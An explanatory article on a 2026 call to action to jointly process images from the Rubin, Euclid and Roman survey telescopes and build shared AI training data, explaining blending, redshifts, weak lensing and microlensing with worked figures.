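# The proposal to combine the Rubin, Euclid and Roman telescopes with AI

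## What was proposed, and the three telescopes involved

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, the European space telescope Euclid and NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope are survey telescopes. A survey telescope works through a large area of sky in a planned order and photographs whatever is there, whereas most telescopes point wherever an astronomer has won time to look. Astronomers use "survey" for both the observing programme and its data. These three telescopes will photograph much of the same sky, at different wavelengths and levels of sharpness. Separate teams process the images with separate software.

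In August 2026, 27 astronomers and allied researchers proposed shared infrastructure for the Rubin, Euclid and Roman telescopes. *The Cross-Survey Decade: A Call to Action* (Rau, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) calls for the software, simulations, data access and paid staff needed to process the telescopes' images together, and for a body of data on which to train AI models. It is a perspective article and does not bind any of the three projects. The lead author, Gioia Rau, works at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps donors fund science. Several co-authors come from the projects, including Tony Tyson, whom Specktor (2026) interviewed as Rubin's chief scientist in *'It's more than a hope, it's a guarantee'*.

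*Scientific American* described the idea in November 2026 as an AI "supertelescope". Rau and colleagues never use that word, and their proposal includes no new telescope.

### Pixels and catalogues

Much of the call to action depends on the difference between pixels and catalogues. A telescope's camera produces an image, a grid of pixels that each record a brightness. Software then finds the objects in the image and lists them in a catalogue, a table with one row per object giving its position, brightness and shape. Astronomers mostly work from the table because it is far smaller and easier to search. But its contents depend on how the software processed the image, especially where it drew the boundaries between objects, and astronomers can't undo that processing from the table alone.

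Suppose two people photograph the same crowd from the same balcony, one with a sharp black-and-white camera and the other with a colour camera that has a smeared lens. Each then lists everyone in their picture. Where a couple stands close together, the first list has two people and no colours, and the second has one broad person in a brownish coat. Comparing the lists reveals the mismatch but can't resolve it. Someone with both photographs could use the sharp one to see where the two people stand, then go back to the smeared one and work out that the brown was a red coat next to a green one.

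Joint pixel processing means measuring objects from the images of several telescopes at once. Forced photometry is a partial version of this, in which brightness is measured in one image at positions found in another. In the early 2000s, astronomers on the Great Observatories Origins Deep Survey used positions and shapes from sharp Hubble images to extract brightnesses from the much blurrier images of Spitzer, an infrared space telescope. Rau and colleagues credit the method with steadier brightness measurements and fewer badly wrong distance estimates than simple catalogue matching gave.

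Forced photometry passes information one way, from the sharp image to the blurred one, so an object missing from the sharp image's catalogue is never measured. A joint fit uses all the images to decide what is there, so it may find objects too faint for any one telescope to detect securely. It is also a much bigger job. The Hubble and Spitzer work covered 330 square arcminutes, less than half the area of the full Moon, while Roman's main imaging survey will cover about 5,000 square degrees, some 55,000 times as much sky.

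### The four requests

Rau and colleagues put joint pixel processing first on their list, along with the means to check it. They want a common calibration of positions, brightnesses, blur and noise across the surveys. They also want simulations that pass one invented sky through a model of each telescope, so that astronomers know the right answer before they test the software. The necessary algorithms have worked in isolated cases, but nobody has tested them at the scale of a whole survey. As a small first step, Rau and colleagues suggest jointly processing cut-out images from Rubin and Roman in a single field where all three surveys overlap, such as Euclid Deep Field South.

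The AI part of the proposal is a request for what the paper calls an "AI-ready data substrate", a shared training set of uniformly processed data from all three surveys, covering billions of objects. It is meant for people who build foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. This request relies on the previous one because the data that would make the training set special would come from joint processing. Model-building can begin before then, however. *Jaisp* (Hemmati, Helou and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in July, describes a foundation model for Rubin and Euclid images and a path to adding Roman later.

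A researcher who wants data on one small patch of sky from all three telescopes must also log in to separate archives, reconcile their coordinate conventions, and match the objects by hand. The paper proposes common standards so that software can fetch matched data from all three without moving the archives to one place. Some of this work has begun. Carnegie Mellon University's *Powering the future of cosmology with AI* describes a shared data service, led by the co-author Rachel Mandelbaum, that would leave each dataset where it is and provide access to them all through one platform.

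The last of the four requests is for staff and careers. The work needs people who know astronomy, software engineering and machine learning, but universities reward published papers more than tools. Rau and colleagues ask for stable, multi-year posts in which building the shared tools is the job. The other requests may depend most on this one because, according to the paper, people do nearly all existing cross-survey work on top of another job.

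The paper argues for acting now, in what it calls "the cheap window", because the surveys can still agree on formats and conventions and avoid extra work later. One of its examples is the projection of coadds, which are images made by aligning and adding many exposures of the same sky. Because the sky is curved and an image is flat, whoever makes a coadd has to choose a flat grid, much as a mapmaker chooses a projection. If two surveys choose the same grid, their pixels line up. Otherwise, somebody later has to resample one set of pixels onto the other, which spreads noise between neighbouring pixels, or add all the individual exposures again.

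That reasoning seems right, though Rau and colleagues don't estimate the cost of either the cheap option or the expensive one. The window is also narrower than it was when they wrote. Rubin's survey is under way, Roman is in orbit, and in November Euclid's team released about 2,000 square degrees of images that it had already processed. But survey teams reprocess old exposures for later releases, which could still adopt a shared grid. They also concede that joint processing can happen "whenever the data are available", and that common conventions would make it simpler and cheaper. Missing the window would therefore make the science more expensive, but still possible. Their closing warning that the window "will not return" is rather stronger than their own argument.

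### How well "supertelescope" fits

Most of what the paper proposes would not require an AI system, or anyone else, to steer the three telescopes towards the same target. Galaxies do not change over a human lifetime, so it makes no difference if Rubin photographs one in 2027 and Roman does so in 2029. The paper includes coordinated observing in a list of steps for observatories, but only "where mission constraints allow".

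The exceptions are objects for which timing matters a great deal. An asteroid moves, and a supernova fades within weeks or months. In microlensing, a star passes in front of a more distant one and briefly magnifies its light. The measurement that Rau and colleagues want comes from watching this from two separate places at the same time. They ask observatories to make it easier for a discovery by one telescope to trigger an observation by another, and to plan observations of the same fields closer together in time.

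AI is the main subject of one request in four. The others also include some AI, for instance in software that separates real objects from camera faults. Most of the work, though, is calibration, simulation, archive standards and hiring.

If the label fits anything, it fits the combined data. Hemmati and colleagues note that the three surveys together will image overlapping sky at wavelengths from about 0.3 to 2 micrometres (near ultraviolet to near infrared), with detail finer than an arcsecond. None of the three does that alone with full colour information over its whole area. The paper also names other surveys that could join later, including SPHEREx, an infrared space telescope, and Gaia, a European mission that mapped the positions of stars.

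### The three telescopes

The table gives the main figures, most of which are the projects' own design values. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, about the width of a 2-centimetre coin seen from 4 kilometres away. A square degree is about the area of sky covered by five full Moons. A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre, and the human eye sees light with wavelengths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres.

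| | Rubin | Euclid | Roman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main mirror | 8.4 m | 1.2 m | 2.4 m |
| Place | Cerro Pachón, Chile, about 2,700 m up | Orbit around a point 1.5 million km from Earth | Orbit around the same point |
| Wavelengths | 0.32–1.05 micrometres, six filters | 0.55–0.9 (one wide visible band) and 0.95–2.0 (three infrared bands) | 0.48–2.3 micrometres |
| Sharpness (width of a star's image) | About 0.7 arcseconds | About 0.15 arcseconds in visible light | About 0.1–0.2 arcseconds |
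| Pixel size on the sky | 0.2 arcseconds | 0.1 (visible), 0.3 (infrared) | 0.11 arcseconds |
| Field of view | 9.6 square degrees | About 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Area of main imaging survey | About 18,000 square degrees | About 14,000 | About 5,000 |
| Data volume | 20 terabytes a night | About 0.1 terabytes a day sent to Earth | 20,000 terabytes over the mission |
| Cost | More than $800 million to build | About €1.4 billion | $4.3 billion |
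| Main funders | US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy | European Space Agency, with national agencies and NASA | NASA |

Rubin has by far the largest mirror and the least sharp images. Its 8.4-metre mirror could in principle resolve about 0.02 arcseconds in red light, but the air above Chile blurs every star to 30 or 40 times that. Euclid and Roman orbit above the air, so their images are nearly as sharp as their mirrors allow. Rubin's advantages are speed and colour. One Rubin exposure covers an area of about 45 full Moons, compared with two or three for Euclid and fewer than two for Roman. Even Roman's field is wide for a space telescope. Stanford's *The universe, decoded* puts the area Roman observes at 100 times Hubble's.

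All three telescopes can overlap on at most the 5,000 or so square degrees that Roman covers, which is less than a third of the sky Rubin will cover. Euclid will also cover much of the rest of Rubin's area, and Rubin alone will cover what remains.

The data volumes for Rubin and Roman come from *AI galaxy hunters are adding to the global GPU crunch* (2026), an April news report. The three entries in that row do not measure quite the same thing, but they give a sense of scale. Rubin would pass Roman's lifetime total after 1,000 nights. According to the same report, the Hubble telescope produces one or two gigabytes a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Rubin produces in a night.

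#### Where each one stands

Rubin produced its first images in 2025 and began its main programme, the ten-year Legacy Survey of Space and Time, at the end of June 2026. Under the plan Moskowitz (2026) described in *Astronomers just began the largest cosmic time-lapse in history*, the world's largest digital camera scans the entire southern sky every few nights. Plait (2026) explained in *This decade-long 'movie' of the sky will be revolutionary* that each exposure uses one of six filters, so colour and depth both build up through repetition. The case for joint processing is strongest for very deep Rubin images, which will take years to accumulate, but Rubin is already issuing alerts about changes in the sky.

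Roman was still on the ground when the call to action appeared. The telescope launched on 30 August 2026, according to JPL's *NASA Releases First Images From Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope* (2026), and NASA showed its first seven images at a scientific meeting in San Francisco on 7 December. One of them, in NASA's *Roman's First Images* (2026), shows a large part of the Carina Nebula complex in a billion pixels and previews a survey of the Milky Way's plane. CBS News' *NASA unveils stunning "first light" images from the Roman Space Telescope* (2026) called the telescope's operation so far "near flawless". This is good news for the proposal but does not test it. The joint Rubin and Roman images that existed when Rau and colleagues wrote were simulated.

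Euclid is the furthest along, with part of its first main data release, DR1, already out. Aussel (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*, describes its two stages. The first, DR1-Foundation, came out on 12 November 2026 with images, spectra and catalogues of around a billion objects, mainly from 1,975 square degrees of the wide survey and 77 square degrees of deeper fields. The second is due in June 2027 and will add the shape measurements and other products that cosmologists need. Leroy and Escoffier (2026), in *Télescope spatial Euclid*, report that the first stage represents 14% of Euclid's programme and includes 900 million galaxies.

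In *Euclid DR1-Foundation*, the blogger telescoper (2026) explained that DR1 is split by level of processing. The November release contains the raw frames and the calibrated images, spectra and basic catalogues. The high-level products designed for cosmology will come later, so no official cosmology results from DR1 will appear before mid-2027. This order suits joint pixel processing, which needs the images first, and those are now public.

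### Blur, overlap, colour and distortion

Four ideas explain the reasons for combining the telescopes, and the first is blur. A star is so distant that it should appear as a point, but every telescope records it as a small smudge. The shape of that smudge is called the point spread function, or PSF. Stars in the same part of an image are smeared into the same shape, which can change between exposures. Rubin's PSF changes from one exposure to the next with the weather, while the PSFs of Euclid and Roman are smaller and much steadier.

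The PSF blurs galaxies as it does stars, so astronomers have to measure it from nearby stars and correct for it to find a galaxy's true shape. The same problem arises when they compare a galaxy's colour across two telescopes. If one telescope spreads the light more widely, a circle of fixed size captures a smaller share of it, and the measured colour is wrong.

Blending occurs when the images of neighbouring objects overlap, much as the two headlights of a distant car look like one light. A sharper telescope can distinguish objects that would otherwise blend. Separating the light of blended objects is called deblending. Rau and colleagues estimate that more than half of sources will be blended once Rubin reaches its full depth. Blending gets worse as the survey continues, because each year of added exposures reveals fainter galaxies in the gaps between the brighter ones.

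Measuring distance is a separate problem. As the universe expands, light on its way to Earth stretches to longer wavelengths, and the amount of stretching, the redshift *z*, tells astronomers how far away a galaxy is. Light emitted at wavelength λ arrives at λ × (1 + *z*). Astronomers can measure redshift reliably by spreading a galaxy's light into a spectrum and finding known features, but this takes far too long to do for billions of faint galaxies. A photometric redshift is an estimate based on the galaxy's colours, meaning its brightness through a handful of filters. Colour is a decent guide for most galaxies, but some have misleading colours that make the estimate completely wrong.

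A galaxy's colours can fit two very different distances. Many galaxies show a sharp drop in brightness below about 0.4 micrometres, and distant ones show another below about 0.12. If Rubin finds a drop at 0.48 micrometres, it could be the first drop in a nearby galaxy at redshift *z* = 0.2 (0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48) or the second in a very distant one at *z* = 2.95 (0.1216 × 3.95 ≈ 0.48). Astronomers call a distance error this large a catastrophic outlier. Infrared images from Euclid or Roman can help distinguish the two, because the distant galaxy should show its other drop at about 1.6 micrometres, beyond the range of Rubin's filters.

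Measuring weak lensing involves all of these difficulties. Matter bends light, so the matter between Earth and a distant galaxy slightly distorts the galaxy's apparent shape. The size and direction of that distortion are called the shear. It is typically around one percent, which is far too small to see in any one galaxy because galaxies naturally vary so much in shape. Shear has to be inferred from many galaxies, just as a thousand trees leaning slightly east suggest a prevailing wind when one leaning tree would not.

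A galaxy's observed shape is roughly its own shape plus the shear. Galaxies' own shapes point in random directions, so they average out over many galaxies and leave the shear. On the usual scale, where 0 is a circle, these shapes scatter by about 0.3, so the random error of an average over *N* galaxies is about 0.3/√*N*. Measuring a shear of 0.01 to within a tenth of its value requires an error of 0.001, and so about 90,000 galaxies. With a billion galaxies, the random error falls to roughly 0.00001.

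At that level, other errors can exceed the random error. If a slightly wrong PSF makes every shear measurement one percent too large, the error is 0.0001, ten times the random error, and another billion galaxies will not reduce it. Errors that do not shrink as data accumulate are called systematic errors. Unrecognised blends also cause them, as do wrong photometric redshifts, because the same distortion implies a different amount of matter if the galaxy is at a different distance. As Hemmati and colleagues put it, cosmology is now "limited by systematics, not statistics".

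## Which measurements need the images combined, and what is gained

Much of the astronomy doesn't need joint pixel processing of the three surveys. Matching finished catalogues takes the least work, since it only pairs each object in one table with the nearest object in another. Forced photometry takes more because it requires returning to one survey's images, and a joint fit to all the images takes the most. Rau and colleagues accept that the surveys' planned public data, or modest extensions such as forced photometry, will be enough for some of their science cases.

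### How often catalogue matching goes wrong

Matching software draws a small circle around an object's position in one catalogue and looks inside it for a partner in the other. An unrelated object may also lie inside. If there are *n* objects per unit area of sky, a circle of radius *r* contains *n*π*r*² of them on average. For objects scattered at random, the chance that it contains none is exp(−*n*π*r*²), so the chance of at least one false match is

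*P* = 1 − exp(−*n*π*r*²)

A circle with a radius of 0.5 arcseconds is a little wider than a star's image in Rubin and covers 0.785 square arcseconds. Away from the Milky Way, a typical sample for cosmology has about 50 galaxies per square arcminute, or 0.0139 per square arcsecond. The circle therefore contains 0.011 unrelated galaxies on average, which gives a 1.1% chance of a false match. The risk grows as the catalogue includes fainter galaxies. Eifler, Simet and colleagues (2020), in *Cosmology with the Wide-Field Infrared Survey Telescope*, expected Rubin to record more than 20 billion galaxies over 18,000 square degrees. That is about 310 per square arcminute, which raises the chance to 6.5%. Galaxies also cluster, so the true rates are somewhat higher.

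Stars in the disc of the Milky Way are far more crowded. Roman will spend 700 hours on a Galactic Plane Survey, and Benjamin, Street and colleagues (2025), in *Roman Galactic Plane Survey Definition Committee Report*, expect its main part to catalogue about 20 billion sources in 691 square degrees. This works out at 2.2 per square arcsecond, 160 times the density of the galaxy sample. At this density, the same circle contains 1.75 unrelated stars on average, and the chance of a false match is 83%. The expected density in the survey's deep fields ranges from 8 million to 160 million sources per square degree, which gives a chance of between 38% and more than 99.9%.

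Shrinking the circle to a radius of 0.1 arcseconds lowers the chance to 7%, but Rubin's positions may be off by more than that radius. Where the density of stars is average, a patch of sky as wide as a star's image in Rubin contains nearly one unrelated Roman star, so a single entry in Rubin's catalogue may be a blend of two or three stars, with a position somewhere between them. Brightness doesn't reliably identify the right match either, because dust dims visible light far more than infrared, and the amount of dust varies from star to star.

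### Sorting the science cases

The table lists the main cases in the call to action and the least processing each one needs. Rau and colleagues specify the processing for some cases, and the rest follows from what each measurement requires.

| Measurement | Least processing needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stars far from the plane of the Milky Way | Catalogue matching | The stars are sparse, so most matches are correct |
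| Distances to asteroids | Catalogue matching | Each telescope only has to supply a position and a time |
| Brightness of supernovae over time | Forced photometry | The position is known, and faint nights count too |
| Very cool stars and the most distant supernovae | Forced photometry | Their absence from Rubin's images is part of the evidence |
| Free-floating planets | Forced photometry in each telescope's images | The measurement compares two records of brightness made at the same time |
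| Stars in the plane of the Milky Way | Forced photometry, fitting neighbours together | Catalogue matches are mostly ambiguous |
| Faint bodies beyond Neptune | Joint pixel processing | They are too faint to find in any one exposure |
| Dwarf and very diffuse galaxies | Joint pixel processing | Either survey alone may miss them |
| Light from around a galaxy's central black hole | Joint pixel processing | The sharp images have to guide the separation from starlight |
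| Weak lensing | Joint pixel processing | Shapes, colours and blends all affect the answer |

Weak lensing is the leading case for joint processing. Forced photometry would help, since Roman's positions would reveal many of Rubin's blends and improve the colours. But galaxy shapes would still be measured from Roman's images alone, without using Rubin's deep images.

The need to combine images is less clear for the plane of the Milky Way. Rau and colleagues ask for joint pixel processing there, but their appendix describes forced photometry, which measures brightness in Rubin's images at the positions in Roman's catalogue. Stars are points with no shapes to measure, so a full joint fit would probably add little if the forced photometry software fits neighbouring stars together.

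No processing can recover light that dust has absorbed. Benjamin and colleagues describe a line of sight along which only one part in 100 million of the green light gets through, compared with 2% at 1.29 micrometres and about 25% in Roman's reddest filter. Rubin's filters all lie at wavelengths shorter than 1.29 micrometres, where even less light survives, and the inner plane is on average not much less dusty than this example. Rubin will therefore mostly add colours for stars in front of the dust or in clearer directions. Kruszyńska, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Synergies between Roman Galactic Plane Survey and other major surveys*, suggest that Roman could look deeper into the dusty regions while Rubin covers a wider area and records how the stars there vary over ten years.

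### Dark energy from weak lensing

Dark energy is the name for whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. Cosmologists describe it by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and fit two numbers, the present value *w*₀ and a rate of change *w*ₐ. If dark energy is a constant property of empty space, *w*₀ is −1 and *w*ₐ is 0. Surveys are usually scored by the figure of merit, which is inversely proportional to the area of the region of *w*₀ and *w*ₐ values that the data would still allow.

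Eifler and colleagues calculated the score for weak lensing combined with the clustering of galaxies. Combining Rubin and Roman over 18,000 square degrees gave a score 2.4 times that of Rubin alone, and 5.5 times that of the same combination over 2,000 square degrees. If the allowed region keeps its shape, a score 2.4 times as high means the error on each number is about a third smaller.

Those figures assume that Roman spends a year and a half photographing Rubin's whole area through one very broad filter, an option that Eifler and colleagues explored before anyone had settled the telescope's programme. (Their abstract attaches the gain to a five-month version, but the calculation uses the longer one.) Roman's main imaging survey will instead cover 5,000 square degrees, and area matters a great deal. Dividing one ratio by the other shows that Rubin alone would score about 2.3 times as high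 as the combination over 2,000 square degrees, even though the combination has nearly twice as many usable galaxies per square arcminute. The overlap can also help to calibrate the rest of Rubin's sky, but this forecast does not include the gain from that.

Some of the gain comes directly from the assumptions. The calculation has 56 adjustable numbers, of which seven describe the universe and 49 describe measurement errors and uncertain physics, such as the tendency of neighbouring galaxies to line up without lensing. Eifler and colleagues had to assume in advance how well astronomers would know many of these. They assumed an uncertainty in shear calibration of 0.3% for Rubin alone and 0.2% with Roman. For the galaxies whose shapes carry the signal, they assumed a typical redshift error of 0.05 × (1 + *z*) for Rubin alone and 0.02 × (1 + *z*) with Roman. They left out catastrophic outliers,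 which they said a fuller study should include.

Any forecast of this kind is valid only if systematic errors stay within the sizes assigned to them. It cannot test that condition, and it leaves out errors that nobody has thought of. If joint processing introduced an unnoticed shear error of 1%, five times the assumed uncertainty, the allowed region would look as small as forecast but could be in the wrong place. Only tests on simulated and real images can find such an error.

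### Distances from colours

In *Photometric Redshifts with the LSST II*, Graham, Connolly and colleagues (2020) examined how much infrared data would improve photometric redshifts. They added the measurement noise expected after ten years of Rubin observations to simulated galaxies with known redshifts, then estimated each galaxy's redshift from other galaxies with similar colours.

For galaxies beyond redshift 1, adding Euclid's infrared bands reduced the scatter of the estimates by about 20% and the number of outliers by about 40%. Roman's deeper infrared data cut the scatter by at least half beyond redshift 1.5 and left only about 2% of all the galaxies as outliers. *The Whole is Greater than the Sum of the Parts* (2015) had forecast half the scatter in the same range and a third as many catastrophic outliers. The improvement starts near redshift 1.5 because the drop in brightness at 0.4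 micrometres is then observed at 1.0 micrometres (0.4 × 2.5), the edge of Rubin's range.

More Rubin exposures would reduce the ordinary scatter more than extra infrared filters would, but only the extra filters substantially reduced the number of gross errors. The infrared data therefore help mainly by reducing gross errors, which Eifler and colleagues left out of their calculation.

For some faint galaxies, adding a noisy infrared measurement made the estimate worse, because it let the software accept more galaxies as similar. The share of outliers can also be misleading. *Cosmology Requirements on Supernova Photometric Redshift Systematics for Rubin LSST* (2020) defines an outlier as an estimate more than three standard deviations from the truth, so adding Roman's data can increase the share of outliers just by shrinking the standard deviation.

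The simulated measurements were also cleaner than real ones will be. Graham and colleagues added no errors from deblending or from differences in sharpness between the telescopes, the problems that joint pixel processing is supposed to solve. Their figures are therefore closer to what a perfect combination would achieve than to what catalogue matching would, and they do not show the difference between the two. The software could also learn from a large simulated sample with exact redshifts, whereas astronomers have spectra for relatively few galaxies that faint.

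### Supernovae

A type Ia supernova is the explosion of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star. After astronomers correct for differences between them, these explosions have nearly the same intrinsic peak brightness, so those that look fainter are farther away. Comparing near and distant ones shows how the expansion of the universe has changed. According to *Synergies between Vera C. Rubin Observatory, Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope* (Rose, Aldering and colleagues, 2021), Rubin should find more than 300,000 of these supernovae around redshift 0.3 to 0.4 and over 10,000 more in deeper fields, out to a redshift of about 1. Roman should find more than 10,000, some of them beyond redshift 2.

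Rose and colleagues state that combining the Rubin and Roman supernova samples would give up to twice the dark-energy figure of merit of separate analyses. They give no derivation in the paper, which was written to request coordination from funding agencies, so the claim deserves less weight than a worked forecast. The gain also depends on calibration. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so a 1% mismatch between the two telescopes' brightness scales would cause a systematic error of about 0.5% in the distances of Roman's supernovae relative to Rubin's.

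Forced photometry is enough for much of this work. Software would subtract an earlier image of the supernova's galaxy from each Rubin image, then measure the light left at the position where Roman found the supernova, even on nights when Rubin detected nothing. Using only the detections would favour nights when noise made the supernova look brighter than it was. The expansion of the universe has shifted most of the light from the most distant supernovae to wavelengths too long for Rubin to detect, so an object that is bright in Roman's images but missing from deep Rubin images is more likely to be a very distant supernova than a nearer explosion.

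Euclid's main plan doesn't include a supernova survey, but the telescope regularly returns to its deep fields. *Type Ia Supernova cosmology combining data from the Euclid mission* (2022) argues for combining observations from those visits with Rubin's, but someone would have to process Euclid's images to find the supernovae.

### Weighing planets that have no star

Free-floating planets, which orbit no star, give off almost no light, so microlensing is the only way to study them across Galactic distances. In a microlensing event, the planet's gravity briefly magnifies a star behind it. The duration of the event depends on the planet's mass, distance and speed across the sky, so the duration alone is not enough to determine any of the three. For example, a heavy planet moving quickly can produce an event as long as that of a light planet moving slowly.

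In *Euclid-Roman joint microlensing survey*, Bachelet, Specht and colleagues (2022) simulated what astronomers could learn by observing the same microlensing events with both telescopes. During an event, the region from which a background star appears magnified sweeps through the solar system. Two telescopes in different places enter this region at different times, and its centre passes closer to one than to the other.

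In one example, a planet as heavy as Jupiter lies halfway to a star 26,000 light-years away. The patch has a radius of about 0.25 au, a quarter of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At a typical speed of about 550,000 kilometres an hour, it takes 2.8 days to move by its own radius. Euclid and Roman can be up to 600,000 kilometres apart, so the peak may reach one telescope about an hour after the other. Roman will photograph these fields every 12 minutes, often enough to measure that delay. The delay and the telescopes' separation give the patch's speed, and the speed and the length of the event give the patch's radius. A small difference in peak brightness between the two telescopes accounts for any separation at right angles to the patch's motion.

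The mass requires one more quantity, the angular Einstein radius θ_E, which measures how far from the planet its gravity strongly bends light. If the planet passes directly in front of the star's disc, it magnifies some parts of the disc more than others. The shape of the event then reveals θ_E as a multiple of the star's angular size, which astronomers can work out from its colour and brightness. The mass is

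*M* = θ_E / (κπ_E)

where π_E is 1 au divided by the patch's radius and κ is a constant, 8.144 milliarcseconds per solar mass. Here θ_E is 0.031 milliarcseconds and π_E is 4, so *M* is about 0.00095 solar masses, the mass of Jupiter.

The forecast assumes two 30-day campaigns a year. If the Galaxy has two Jupiter-mass free-floating planets for every ordinary star, the telescopes would jointly detect about 490 events a year. They could measure the patch's radius in 450 of them but the planet's mass in only 18 or 19, because few planets cross the star's disc. If there are instead ten Earth-mass planets per star, the telescopes would detect 130 events and measure the masses of about 30 planets. Both abundances are based on hints in earlier surveys, and the predicted numbers would rise or fall with them.

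No such campaign is scheduled. *Historic microlensing events in the euclid Galactic Bulge Survey* (2025) treats it as something to propose if Euclid's mission is extended. It also puts each of Euclid's two yearly windows for viewing these fields at about 23 days, which would reduce the forecast yields by roughly a quarter. The main requirement is that the telescopes observe at the same time. Rau and colleagues write that the observations "have to be processed together", but Bachelet and colleagues needed only a record of brightness from each telescope, and they fitted these records together.

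The same geometry works for asteroids. Roman is 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, so it can see an asteroid 150 million kilometres away up to 0.6 degrees from where Rubin sees it, slightly more than the width of the full Moon. That shift gives the asteroid's distance immediately, which helps astronomers judge whether it might hit Earth. Very faint bodies beyond Neptune are harder, because software has to assume a motion for the object, shift each exposure to follow it, and add the exposures together. Astronomers have done this within single surveys but not across two.

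### Euclid's preview of the Galactic bulge

One combination of Euclid and Roman is already under way. From 2027, Roman is due to watch 1.7 square degrees of the Galactic bulge, the crowded central part of the Milky Way, for microlensing. On 23 and 24 March 2025, Euclid interrupted its main survey to photograph nine fields there, covering 4.8 square degrees. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q2)* (Beaulieu, Bachelet and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting images.

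In most microlensing events the lens is a star, and a planet around it can add a short extra change in brightness. This change gives the planet's mass only as a fraction of its star's, so astronomers also need to measure the star's mass. During the event, the lens star and the background star are too close together to tell apart. But they typically move relative to each other by about 5 milliarcseconds a year, so an image taken years earlier or later may show them slightly apart. Their separation gives their relative speed, and the image also shows the lens star's brightness. Both help determine the lens star's mass.

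Bachelet and colleagues forecast that an early Euclid image would give the relative speed to within 10% for 29% of events, and the lens star's brightness to within 0.1 magnitudes, or about 10%, for 42%. They simulated 432 events with relatively bright lens stars and assumed the image was taken about five years before Roman's launch, but the real images were taken only 17 months before it. *An HST Wide Field Survey of the Galactic Bulge* (2026) reports that, for pairs of stars that still partly overlap, the precision of the mass improves with the cube of the time between images. Euclid's real exposures were 400 seconds instead of the simulated 300, which improves precision by only about 15%. Beaulieu and colleagues cite the original percentages for the real survey. Those percentages look optimistic for Roman's first events, though less so for events several years into its mission.

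Older events do not have this problem. By 2023, ground-based telescopes had recorded 7,801 microlensing events in the area Euclid photographed, including 51 with published planetary systems. The two stars in OGLE-2005-BLG-390, a planetary event from 2005, have had 20 years to separate. At the typical speed, they would now be about 0.1 arcseconds apart, the width of one Euclid pixel. Hubble is also photographing the area, but *Predictions of the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Galactic Exoplanet Survey. IV* (2025) gives its coverage as about 65% of Roman's less dusty bulge fields. Euclid covered all of them in about 24 hours.

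The preview also shows, on real images, how much a catalogue depends on software. In a patch about 100 arcseconds across around OGLE-2005-BLG-390, Euclid's standard catalogue lists 7,962 sources. With a different star-finding program, Beaulieu and colleagues found 18,792 in a single exposure of the same patch, and 31,693 after combining all 16 exposures. Euclid's team designed the standard software for much emptier parts of the sky, and the paper warns against using its bulge catalogue to study populations of stars. The standard catalogue therefore omits three-quarters of the stars that can be found in the images, and matching it to Roman's catalogue would not supply the missing stars' brightnesses in Euclid's images.

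## Aligning the images and separating overlapping objects

Astronomers need to work from the image pixels to recover the bulge stars that Euclid's standard catalogue leaves out and to separate galaxies that blend together in Rubin's images. Joint pixel processing starts by matching the telescopes' images in position, brightness and blur, and by marking the faults in each. Software then places the images on a common grid, finds the objects, separates those that overlap and measures them. Small errors in the early steps can cause large errors in the measurements, even in a case with only two stars.

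### Two stars 0.3 arcseconds apart

Suppose an astronomer knows exactly where the two stars are and only wants their brightnesses. Each star's image has the shape of the PSF, so software can place one copy of the PSF at each position and adjust the two heights until their sum matches the pixels. This gets harder as the copies become more alike. If the PSF is a Gaussian, or bell curve, the overlap between two copies a distance *d* apart is

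ρ = exp(−*d*²/4σ²)

where σ is the width of a star's image at half its peak brightness, divided by 2.355. An overlap of 1 means that the stars coincide, and an overlap near 0 means that they are well separated. For faint stars, most of the noise comes from the glow of the sky. The variance of each measured brightness, which is the square of its typical error, is then larger than for an isolated star by a factor of

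1/(1 − ρ²)

A star's image in Rubin is about 0.7 arcseconds wide, so σ is 0.30 arcseconds, ρ is 0.78 and the factor is 2.5. The variance is inversely proportional to exposure time, so ten years of Rubin images would measure each star only as well as four years would if it were alone. At Roman's sharpness the factor is about 1, so the second star makes almost no difference. The table gives the factor for three separations.

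| Separation (arcseconds) | Rubin (image 0.7 wide) | Euclid, visible light (0.15) | Roman (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The total light of the pair is much easier to measure than its division between the stars. If the stars are 0.3 arcseconds apart, Rubin would measure the total almost as precisely as the brightness of one isolated star. But any light the fit wrongly assigns to one star comes from the other. If the fit makes this error in a blue filter but not in a red one, one star looks too blue and the other too red.

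This calculation assumes that the stars' positions are known. If they aren't, the fit also has to find them, and moving the two copies slightly changes the image in nearly the same way as transferring light between them. With both positions free, Rubin's factor rises from 2.5 to about 160, while Roman's stays within 2% of 1. If Rubin could measure an isolated star's brightness to 1%, its error for the same star in this pair would be about 13%. Rubin would need more than 60 times the exposure to make up for not having Roman's positions. Even this assumes that there are known to be two stars. Otherwise, the software fits a single star between them with their combined brightness, and the error it reports doesn't account for the mistake.

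### How many objects overlap

Rau and colleagues cite *Effects of overlapping sources on cosmic shear estimation* (2021) for their claim that more than half of Rubin's sources are blended. In that paper, Sanchez, Mendoza and colleagues simulated one square degree of sky at Rubin's full ten-year depth and found that about 62% of the galaxies Rubin could detect received at least 1% of the light in their pixels from neighbours. The claim is therefore correct under a lenient definition of blending. A galaxy near the detection limit has a brightness error of more than 10% anyway, so 1% of stray light hardly matters for that galaxy, although it may matter in an average over millions.

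Astronomers can't discard the blends, because galaxies with more than roughly 2% stray light supplied 38% of the information about shear in the same simulation. Overlaps also reduced the effective number of galaxies by about 18%, even with ideal software that knows how many objects there are.

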